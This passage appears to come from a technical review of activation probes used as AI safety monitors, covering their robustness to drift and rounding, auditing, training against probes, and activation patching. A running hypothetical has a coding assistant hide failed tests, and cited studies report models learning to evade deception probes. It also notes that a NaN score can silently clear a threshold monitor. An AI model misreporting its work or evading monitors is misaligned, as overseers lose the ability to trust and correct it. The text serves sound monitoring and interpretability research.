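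The use of synthetic text may matter more than the size of the shift. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on one to ten real spam e-mails plus imitations by GPT-4o mini. At ten or twenty times the original number of examples, SAE probes kept improving, while the gains for linear probes tapered off. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that probes trained on too much of the language model's writing begin to fit its style. If features are less sensitive to that style, this would help explain the result at Rakuten, where all the training messages were synthetic. However, spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the test e-mails came from the same collection as the real training e-mails.

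Goodfire also points to its smaller dictionary, which has 8 features per activation dimension, while most earlier work used 32. A larger dictionary may split one concept into several narrow features, and a small training set might not include examples of all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found almost no difference between dictionaries of 16,000 and a million features, although they did not vary the size on shifted data. The number of features active at once mattered more, with higher numbers producing better probes. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, a larger SAE did worse than a smaller one, but it also had fewer active features. Goodfire's own results weaken the explanation further, because its SAE probe still won in a Japanese-only comparison that used 32 features per dimension.

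Another difference is that Rakuten's probe labels individual tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts. A phone number occupies a few neighbouring tokens, but harmful intent may depend on the entire request. Reading tokens separately helps to find personal data. In *Speculative Probing* (2026), a classifier that read one combined vector for a long document was right in 72% of cases, compared with 100% for a MultiMax probe, which takes the highest-scoring tokens. But that MultiMax probe read raw activations, as did Goodfire's raw probe, which also labelled individual tokens. The task format may make features more useful, but it can't be the whole explanation.

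The evidence for language is more direct. On data similar to the training data, Goodfire's SAE probes beat raw probes in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. The Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so language was not the only difference. Both the SAE and the probe at Rakuten had seen Japanese during training. In the "living room" example, which seems to contradict the Japanese result, the probe was trained on English and then applied to French. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports strong results from using a few SAE features to classify toxic text in several languages, without training a further classifier. Features can therefore work across languages, although this doesn't establish that they work better than raw activations.

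The type of classifier may also have contributed, though Goodfire does not list it among its explanations. Goodfire's SAE probe used a random forest and its main raw probe used XGBoost, both of which are built from decision trees. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept whichever classifier performed best for each kind of input. A decision tree checks one number at a time, for instance whether it is above 2. If the SAE has a feature for phone numbers, one check may be enough to find them. In the raw activation, the same concept may be a direction that involves thousands of dimensions, which a tree can only approximate with many separate checks. Those extra checks give the tree more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

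The attention probes support this explanation to some extent. They read activations through dot products, and they kept more of their accuracy on real messages than the tree-based raw probe. The tests with wrong labels also fit the explanation. In those tests, Goodfire used random forests for nearly all of its probes and found an advantage for features even in English, while Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression and found none. Still, Goodfire's attention probes did worse than its SAE probe after extensive tuning, so the classifier probably accounts for only part of the difference. Testing a linear probe with the same token labels on the same real messages would help settle the question.

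### Using features to check the data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether feature labels could be used to find and remove what a probe had learned by mistake. For three tasks with distribution shift, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their labels seemed. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it, and did not help on the third. The labels were also sometimes misleading. In the "living room" task, o1 ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, but that feature did best of the eight on the French texts.

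Fomin used a test that doesn't depend on labels. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after retraining without dataset i, then

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A value below 0.5 means that leaving out one particular dataset more than halves the feature's weight or reverses its sign. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% fell below 0.5 on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7. Features evidently still reflect quirks in the training data. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from more accurately with SAE features (96.6%) than with raw activations from the same layer (86.4%).

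Removing the 14 suspect features from the Llama probe changed its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information. Correcting the training data is more promising. When Smith and colleagues inspected the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found one that responded to question marks. Every harmful example was an instruction, so questions appeared only in the harmless dataset. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, which also improved the raw probe and so made it somewhat harder for SAEs to outperform.

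Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar faults in data, such as AI-written texts ending in a full stop more often than human ones. They could also find these faults by checking which words activated an ordinary probe, but the features made the job much easier. Because the faults are in the data, a developer can check the training examples with an SAE for a small open model and then run a probe on the production model's raw activations.

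## Keeping a probe accurate after deployment

Correcting the training data makes a probe better at launch, but its weights then stay the same while the hardware, the model and the users change. A developer can test for changes in the hardware and the model with a fixed set of labelled texts. Changes in users are harder to notice, because nobody knows the true labels of most real conversations.

### The same text at a different batch size

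Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. The number format bfloat16, common in language models, has no values between 1 and about 1.008. If a program adds 0.003 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and so does adding another 0.003. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds up to about 1.008. On graphics chips, the order of additions can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Batch size varies with how busy a live service is, so the same text can produce slightly different activations.

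In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how changes in batch size and numerical precision affect probes. Khatri trained 768 probes to detect spam or judge the sentiment of film reviews, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on activations computed at a batch size of 4 and one precision, then tested at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and at other precisions.

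For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and about one verdict in 1,300 changed. For probes that read the twentieth token of the answer, 2.76% of verdicts changed, although accuracy changed by only 0.31 points on average. Most of the changed verdicts don't affect accuracy because those that become right offset those that become wrong. The table illustrates this with 10,000 hypothetical texts, using numbers chosen to resemble the twentieth-token results.

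| | Right in second run | Wrong in second run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in first run | 8,650 | 150 | 8,800 |
| Wrong in first run | 120 | 1,080 | 1,200 |
| Total | 8,770 | 1,230 | 10,000 |

Accuracy falls by 0.3 points, from 88.0% to 87.7%, but 270 verdicts, or 2.7%, have changed. The share of changed verdicts is nine times the drop in accuracy. For probes on the prompt, Khatri's ratio was about two. The changes would also barely show in the flag rate. In 488,070 comparisons at the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts switched from negative to positive and 6,813 the other way, so the number of positives fell by only 142.

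Most of these verdicts changed because the model had generated different text. When two next tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. In bfloat16, when only the batch size changed, the two runs had diverged by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Across all comparisons at that position, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the answers had diverged, compared with 0.15% where they matched. With 32-bit numbers, varying only the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts.

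Rounding should therefore matter little for the Gemini probes, which score prompts. The Claude probes score answers, which may differ between two runs of the same request, so the probe results may differ too. Both results may be correct, since one answer may be more harmful than the other. But a reviewer who resends a user's request to check an old alarm may score a different answer from the one that triggered it. Khatri's remedies include reprocessing the finished text in a fixed configuration, or using software that gives the same result at every batch size.

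Spam and sentiment are fairly easy tasks, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they have to work at low false-positive rates on harder text. One configuration failed completely because Gemma 3 4B produced activations too large for the 16-bit format float16, which became the error value "not a number". In most programming languages, testing whether this value is above a threshold returns "false", so a monitor that flags only scores above a threshold would clear every input unless it also checked for the error.

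### Fine-tuning, compression and new versions

Developers often quantise a model (store its weights with fewer bits) or fine-tune it for a new purpose. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes and tested them again after twelve such changes. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only a small addition to the weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantised model. The table gives the share of 2,520 comparisons in which a probe deteriorated badly.

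| Change to the model | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

The results also depended on what the probe detected. Probes for personal data had a large drop in 57% of comparisons, compared with only 8% for probes trained on XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. Probes trained on four base models still worked, unchanged, on chat and reasoning models derived from them. This may be because those probes were also trained on XSTest and so may be unusually robust.

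The AUC of Duan's harmfulness probes fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Retraining usually solves the problem. In 42 cases where Duan retrained a probe on the changed model, retraining typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan does not report how much work this took, but it should be little if the old labels still apply, as they do when they mark whether a text asks for help with an attack. The developer then only has to run the new model on the old texts. For 8,000 texts of 500 tokens each, that is four million tokens, or about four full-length Gemini inputs. If the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as hiding a failed test, the developer has to collect and label new sessions, which takes far more work.

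Duan also repaired probes without labels. This method runs the same texts through the old and the new model and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation x into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then reads Ax. Because

w · (Ax) = (Aᵀw) · x

the developer can calculate the weights Aᵀw once, and the repaired probe costs no more to run than before. All 111 cases that needed repair met Duan's criterion, which was lenient: the probe had to regain half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70. But the probes for personal data did much better than that and returned to about their original AUC. The developer does need to keep the old model, or its activations on some texts, to fit the matrix.

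If a new generation of a model has activations of a different length, the old probe weights don't fit. One solution is to describe each activation by its similarity to the activations of a set of reference texts, which any model can process. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion reached an AUC of 0.948 on exam questions, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the large model. Moving a probe in the other direction gave results near chance. Rakuten avoids the problem because its probes read a separate model, which can stay the same when the main one changes.

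### Changes in what users send

Users can change while the model stays the same. For example, news of a software flaw may prompt thousands of harmless questions about attacks. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the share of those that the monitor catches and q its false-positive rate, the flag rate is

F = πr + (1 − π)q

Without labels, a developer knows only the flag rate, F. Suppose a monitor flags 0.05% of a million exchanges a day, or 500. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 22, the square root of 500, so 600 flags in a day would be a clear sign of change. The cause could be more attacks or more false alarms. F can also stay level while r falls and q rises. Tracking F separately for each language, subject and customer makes such changes less likely to cancel out.

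Scoring a fixed set of texts every day helps to explain why a probe's flag rate has shifted. If the scores on those texts change, the model or the serving setup has changed. If they stay the same, users are probably sending different text.

Reviewers can estimate the share of alarms that are right by labeling a random sample. If 20 of 200 sampled alarms are right, the share among all alarms is about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. Misses are much harder to count. Suppose 100 of ten million exchanges are harmful and the monitor misses them all. A random sample of 10,000 cleared exchanges would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average, so reviewers would probably find none. They could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor had missed fewer than about 3,000.

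Reviewers can find more misses in the same time if they concentrate on the cleared exchanges with the highest scores. Suppose they read 1,000 of the top 50,000 and find two harmful ones. Each exchange they read represents 50 in that group, so the estimate is 100 misses, though with only two cases anything from 12 to 360 is plausible. This sample can't reveal harmful exchanges with low scores. To look for those, the developer can run a prompted language model as a judge on a random sample of the cleared traffic and have people read the cases it flags. This should help because probes and language models seem to make different mistakes.

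Audits also produce new *hard negatives*, which are harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts in the OR-Bench dataset that are harmless but written to sound harmful. A developer can add some recent false alarms to the training data, labelled as harmless, and keep others for testing. Adding only false alarms would make the probe flag less of everything, so the new data should include recent attacks too. McKenzie and colleagues found that a few dozen examples can be enough.

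### Training a model on a probe's score

A developer who can detect a fault may also want to train it away, and penalising high probe scores during training takes little extra compute. But a low score after training would be ambiguous, because the coding assistant might have stopped hiding failed tests or might still be hiding them in a way the probe no longer detects.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in March 2025. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned against optimising on a detector in 2022. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* shares their objection to straightforward versions of the idea for language models, but supports research into other versions. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method, is more confident in *Intentionally designing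 the future of AI*. It concedes that a model will learn to fool a probe if developers simply train against it, but argues that fairly simple changes can prevent this.

The experiments support parts of both positions. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models against deception probes on programming tasks where cheating on tests arises naturally. Some models stayed honest, while others learned to deceive in ways the probes missed.

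Goodfire's main evidence is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper by its own researchers. They used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting or withdrawing false claims. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so training could raise the reward only by changing the text, not how the copy represented it. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for a large language model with web search. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model's own answers becoming more accurate. The rest came from detecting and correcting claims as the model wrote. The reward probes still worked on the trained model, though Prasad and colleagues say further training might change this.

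*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, penalised the activations directly. With a single probe, the training loss was

L = (1/n) Σₜ max(0, 1 + zₜ) + βK

Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, positive if the probe rates the token as harmful, and n is the number of tokens. K measures how far the model's behaviour on ordinary requests has moved from the original, and β is the weight on K. A token adds nothing to the first term once its score is −1 or lower.

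When the probe stayed fixed, the first term fell to zero but the model kept complying with harmful requests. Updating the probe after every training step made harmful answers much less common. In a separate experiment on honesty, a model's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. But the models trained against harmfulness rarely refused outright. They often reinterpreted the request, for example by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas, or they wrote broken text.

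New probes trained on the finished models worked almost as well as those trained on the originals, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. This is evidence against the claim that such training always makes a model unreadable. But the main test used held-out examples from the probes' own training datasets, so it shows that the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless examples of that kind, not that a probe would catch the faults left in the models' own behaviour.

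A developer who trains on one probe therefore needs a separate check that was not used in training. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute and testing with ones that need more, such as activation oracles, but acknowledges that tools with shared assumptions may share weaknesses. A test probe can also influence the released model without being part of the training loss, for example if a developer trains ten versions and releases the one that scores lowest on that probe.

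### Records that make a verdict checkable

To let somebody else reproduce and judge a probe's verdict, a maintainer would have to log:

- **The exact tokens scored**, including the model's answer, because sending the prompt again may produce different text. These logs contain private conversations, so they need access limits and a deletion date.
- **The model version**, with any fine-tuning and quantisation.
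- **The probe version**, with its weights, layer, rule for combining tokens and threshold.
- **The serving configuration**: numerical precision, batch size, chip and software. Khatri recommends stating this alongside any test of a monitor, together with the share of individual verdicts that change between configurations.
- **The score itself**, the score from any second classifier, and the action that followed. A score just above the threshold may fall below it on a rerun through rounding alone, while a large difference points to a change in the text, the model or the probe.
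- **Audit results**, with the reviewer's label and the chance that the exchange had of entering the sample. Without that chance, nobody can turn the two harmful exchanges in the earlier example into an estimate of 100.
- **Any use of the probe in training**, or in choosing between versions of the model.

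## How activation patching finds a responsible component

Activation patching can help find which part of the model makes the coding assistant hide a failed test. A developer replaces one component's activation, lets the model compute the rest as usual, and measures how the output changes.

Suppose the assistant reports the failure in one session and hides it in another, and the instructions differ by only a few words. Both reports begin "The last test", and the next word is either "fails" or "passes". The developer measures the logit difference, which here is the model's score, or logit, for "fails" minus its score for "passes". There are three kinds of run:

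- **Clean run:** the model processes the honest session, and the developer stores its activations. The logit difference is 4.0.
- **Corrupted run:** the model processes the other session. The logit difference is −1.0, so "passes" is the likelier word.
- **Patched run:** the model processes the corrupted session again, but with one component's activation copied from the clean run.

The normalised effect of the patch is

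(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If restoring attention head A gives a logit difference of 2.0, its effect is (2.0 + 1.0)/(4.0 + 1.0), or 0.6. If restoring head B gives −0.5, its effect is 0.1, so A is the better candidate.

The developer repeats this for every component of interest. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large components, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and then moving to heads, neurons or SAE features.

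### Sufficient to restore, necessary to keep

The developer can also do the reverse and put A's corrupted activation into the clean run. Suppose the logit difference then falls only from 4.0 to 3.0, a loss of 0.2 on the same scale. A's clean activation is then enough to make the assistant report the failure in the corrupted run, but it is hardly necessary for that report in the clean run.

One explanation is that another head compensates. If A normally adds 3.0 to the logit difference, losing it should have left a difference of 1.0, so the other head made up 2.0 of the loss. Such backup heads do little until something disrupts the head they duplicate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up about 70% of a loss.

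Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, which they call denoising, tests whether a component is *sufficient to restore* the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, or noising, tests whether it is *necessary to maintain* it. The two tests can find different components:

- If the assistant reports the failure only when heads A **and** B both signal it, restoring one head does nothing, but corrupting either one stops the report.
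- If a signal from A **or** B is enough, restoring either head brings the report back, but corrupting only one does nothing.

Restoring one component can be enough to restore a behaviour even when the behaviour begins elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, because that activation already includes the head's contribution. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer, so noising identifies the whole chain.

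An attention head in a late layer of a coding assistant might have a large effect only because it passes on a result that an earlier layer computed. Path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another, can help trace that result back to the earlier layer.

### The contrast decides what patching can find

Patching finds components that respond to the difference between the two texts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the answer a country. If one session in the coding example used Python and the other Java, the sweep would also pick up components that track the programming language.

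In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much such choices matter. One of their tasks uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had mapped the attention heads that do this in GPT-2 small, including three that copy the right name into the answer. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and measured the logit difference, patching found only one of these three. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

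They also compared two ways of corrupting a text. One swaps a key word for a similar one, such as "the Eiffel Tower" for "the Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the vectors of the key words. On factual questions put to GPT-2 XL, the largest effect in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as large with noise as with swapping.

Part of the reason may be that noise disrupts the model more generally. In clean runs, the name-copying heads gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. After a swap they kept this pattern with the names reversed, but after noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that control them had a normalised effect of 1.04 after a swap and 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words where possible. The replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original, so that each activation has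 a counterpart in the other text.

Without a suitable second text, a developer can replace an activation with zeros or with its average over many texts. Zero is an arbitrary value for an activation. If a head always writes the same vector and later layers rely on it, zeroing the head causes damage unrelated to failed tests. An average keeps that constant part but removes everything that varies between texts, including the topic and the language. Using an activation *resampled* from a matched text changes less, and later layers are more likely to process it normally.

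### One set of runs, three measures

The choice of measure can change the result even when the runs are the same. The table applies three measures to the earlier example, assuming that "fails" and "passes" are the only plausible next words. The last row shows the loss.

| Patch | Logit difference | Probability of "fails" | Likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restored in the corrupted run | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1 |
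| B restored in the corrupted run | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A corrupted in the clean run | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |

Probability changes quickly when the two words have similar scores and slowly when one scores much higher. It therefore exaggerates A's effect in the corrupted run and nearly hides it in the clean run. Checking only which word is more likely gives A all the credit and B none, although B also helps.

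Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. Patching one head known to hurt the answer lowered the probability by 0.022, just short of their detection threshold, though measuring the logit difference did reveal this head.

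Both guides prefer the logit difference, but it can make a patch that only breaks the model look effective. Such a patch might leave "fails" and "passes" equally likely. The logit difference would then rise from −1.0 to 0, an effect of 0.2, which is twice that of head B. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the score of each answer separately. If "passes" became less likely but "fails" did not become more likely, the patch may only have done damage.

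### Patching several layers at once

Some studies restore several neighbouring layers together because single layers have small effects. On GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. Joint patches of three, five and ten MLP layers gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or the joint patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. A joint patch's result describes the whole group, so a developer can't attribute it to the middle layer.

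Joint patches are more useful for checking a finished hypothesis. If a developer believes that five heads are responsible for the honest report, they can corrupt every other component at once and see whether the model still gives that report. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using varied texts for this check, since a result from one narrow set of prompts is weak evidence about how the model behaves on others. Passing the check doesn't prove that all five heads are needed.

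### Patching a single direction

A component can carry several concepts at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in its activation. If v is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

x_patched = x_corrupted + (v · x_clean − v · x_corrupted) v

This patch changes the activation only along the direction v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the model's answer even if the component plays no part in producing it.

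Take an activation with only two numbers. The first differs between the texts, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is the same in both texts:

- clean activation: (4, 0)
- corrupted activation: (0, 0)

Copying the whole activation changes only the unused number, so the answer stays the same. If we instead patch only along v = (1, 1)/√2, the patched activation is (2, 2), because the projection onto v is 4/√2 in the clean activation and 0 in the corrupted one. The answer changes because the second number is now 2, a value it has in neither text.

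Researchers often find the direction v with distributed alignment search, which trains v to have a large effect on the output. This training can favour such mixtures. On the sentences about John and Mary, Makelov and colleagues found such a mixture in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction that does carry the relevant information, and further experiments confirmed its role.

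In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad and would also cover intuitive, desirable explanations. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the whole activation, a practical check that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the part along v raises the second number by 2 and the remaining part lowers it by 2, so the total is zero. When a direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, it is therefore because the remaining part has an opposing effect. The larger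 effect isn't evidence that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

In one experiment, patching a direction trained on film reviews moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as patching the whole activation did. Training directions to match the whole activation's effect, rather than to maximize their own, removed most of the excess. If a direction in the coding assistant had an effect of 0.9 and the whole component had an effect of only 0.1, the developer would need to explain the gap before treating the direction as the cause.

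### Estimating a thousand patches from one gradient

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Testing all 1,024 heads on one pair of texts takes 1,024 patched runs, in addition to the clean and corrupted ones. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the logit difference changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. One backward pass computes it for every head. The estimate is in logits, so the developer normalises it by dividing by the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one.

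The method assumes that the logit difference keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from the corrupted activation to the clean one. Suppose that for head A it instead follows a curve, where t is the fraction of the way:

−1 + t + 1.5t² + 0.5t³

At t = 1 this gives 2.0, as in the real patch. But the initial rate is only 1, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 1.0 instead of 3.0 and a normalised effect of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

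Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for the curve by adding a second-order term:

change ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the difference between the two activations, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ without computing all of H. For head A, the extra term is 1.5, so the predicted rise is 2.5 and the effect is 0.5. Splitting the patch into two equal steps and correcting each one gives a predicted rise of 2.875 and reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.125.

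The curvature mostly comes from the layers after the component. When Zhang and Wang corrected using only the curvature of the neuron they were patching, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. The table shows how well their full correction worked on several tasks. The name task is the one with John and Mary. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

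| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The five-step correction works very well on names in GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia, the difference between the activations is so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual questions, even five steps leave most of the error in place. Zhang and Wang also report that the one-step correction cuts errors on attention heads by 72–90%, but their detailed results show that these are medians over all heads. A developer looking for the cause of a fault cares most about the few heads with large effects, where the gains are often much smaller.

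They propose a reliability score to flag estimates that need attention:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

For head A, this is 1.5. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by its true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's score was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

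Computing the score R requires the second-order term, so a developer who has R already has the one-step correction. R is therefore more useful for choosing which heads should get a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

Exact patching may also take less compute than it seems. Zhang and Wang put another method, which needs 10,240 forward and backward passes per text on Llama, at about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching needs 1,024 forward passes per text. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, exact patching would take about 20 GPU-hours per task, within the 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours they give for the one-step correction on their largest models. A developer could therefore use plain attribution patching to make a generous shortlist of heads, then test each one with an exact patch. A shortlist of 30 would have included the GPT-2 head that ranked 27th.

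### Preference pairs as ready-made contrasts

The fault may also lie in the model that graded the assistant during training. This grader is often a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between answers and then used to score new ones. It may give higher scores to reports that hide failed tests.

The training data for reward models consists of preference pairs: one prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying these models, uses the preferred answer as the clean text and the rejected one as the corrupted text. The measure is equally simple, because a reward model's output is a single number:

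r = w · h + b

Here h is the final activation at the last token, and w and b are fixed after training. By default, the library copies activations from the rejected answer into the preferred one. It divides the change in score by the original score gap between the two answers, so an effect of 1 means the patch removed the preference.

Nadaf compared patching with a simpler measure, the dot product of w with each component's output, which is the amount the component adds directly to the score. This is different from the gradient estimate used in attribution patching. Across the 64 attention and MLP layers of each model, the rank correlation between patching and the dot product averaged −0.256 for the reward model Skywork and −0.027 for another, ArmoRM. Nadaf acknowledges that using only three pairs per model is a limitation. Patching all 64 layers for one pair took about 30 minutes on a single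 GPU.

On one Skywork pair, the last MLP layer had the largest direct contribution, at 5.60 points, but patching the last few MLP layers had almost no effect. Nadaf suggests that parallel paths compensate, but no later component could make up for the loss of the last MLP layer, because only a normalisation step and the scoring formula follow it.

The way the library handles answers of different lengths may explain the result better. It copies activations only up to the end of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its original activation, so a patch to the last MLP layer can't affect the score.

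Patching the first MLP layer had the opposite result. It changed the score by 30.31 points, although the scores of the two answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs differ by only 6.4 on average. The copied activations came from different words at the same positions, so the patch may have garbled the answer instead of transferring what made the other answer worse. Zhang and Nanda likewise set aside the first layers of GPT-2 when they looked for where facts are stored, because its first MLP layer strongly affects the output on any task.

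Better-matched pairs would avoid both problems. For the coding assistant, a developer could write two reports of equal length that differ only in whether the last test "fails" or "passes". Each activation from one report would then have a counterpart in the other, and the developer could use patching to trace how the reward model responds to the false claim.

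## Whether finding the component helps to repair it

Once patching has singled out a component, the natural next step is to repair that component. This plan depends on three assumptions:

- Patching finds the part of the model that carries the behaviour.
- Changing that part changes the behaviour, and works better than changing some other part.
- The change leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

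Patching with well-matched texts gives good evidence for the first assumption. It gives much weaker evidence for the other two, because a patch replaces an activation in a single run, while a repair usually changes the weights and so affects every later conversation.

The part that "carries" a behaviour can also mean more than one thing. In the coding assistant, an attention head may pass information about the failed test from the test output to the report, while the tendency to write "passes" may be stored in the weights of an earlier MLP layer. The best place to edit may be a third place, because the residual stream is a sum and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote. If layer 8 adds 3 to the score for "passes", editing layer 20 to subtract 3 has the same direct effect on that score as stopping layer 8 from adding it.

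### Rewriting facts where tracing finds them

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made the best-known attempt to locate a component and then edit it. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much each restoration raised the probability of "Seattle".

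Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject as they process the end of its name. Zhang and Nanda's later comparison suggests that noise exaggerates the effect in these layers.

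The researchers then tested the idea by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one matrix W in an MLP layer as a lookup table, in which a key vector k goes in and a value vector Wk comes out. The key identifies the subject, and the value contains what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the subject's key k\*, averaged over texts with different beginnings. It then searches for a value v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer while keeping the model's general description of the subject stable. Finally, it changes the matrix:

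W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (u · k\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

C is a matrix that summarises the layer's keys on Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, scaled by

(u · k) / (u · k\*)

If C were the identity matrix, a landmark whose key had the same length as k\* and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it would get a tenth of the change. So even a precise edit to one layer can affect related facts.

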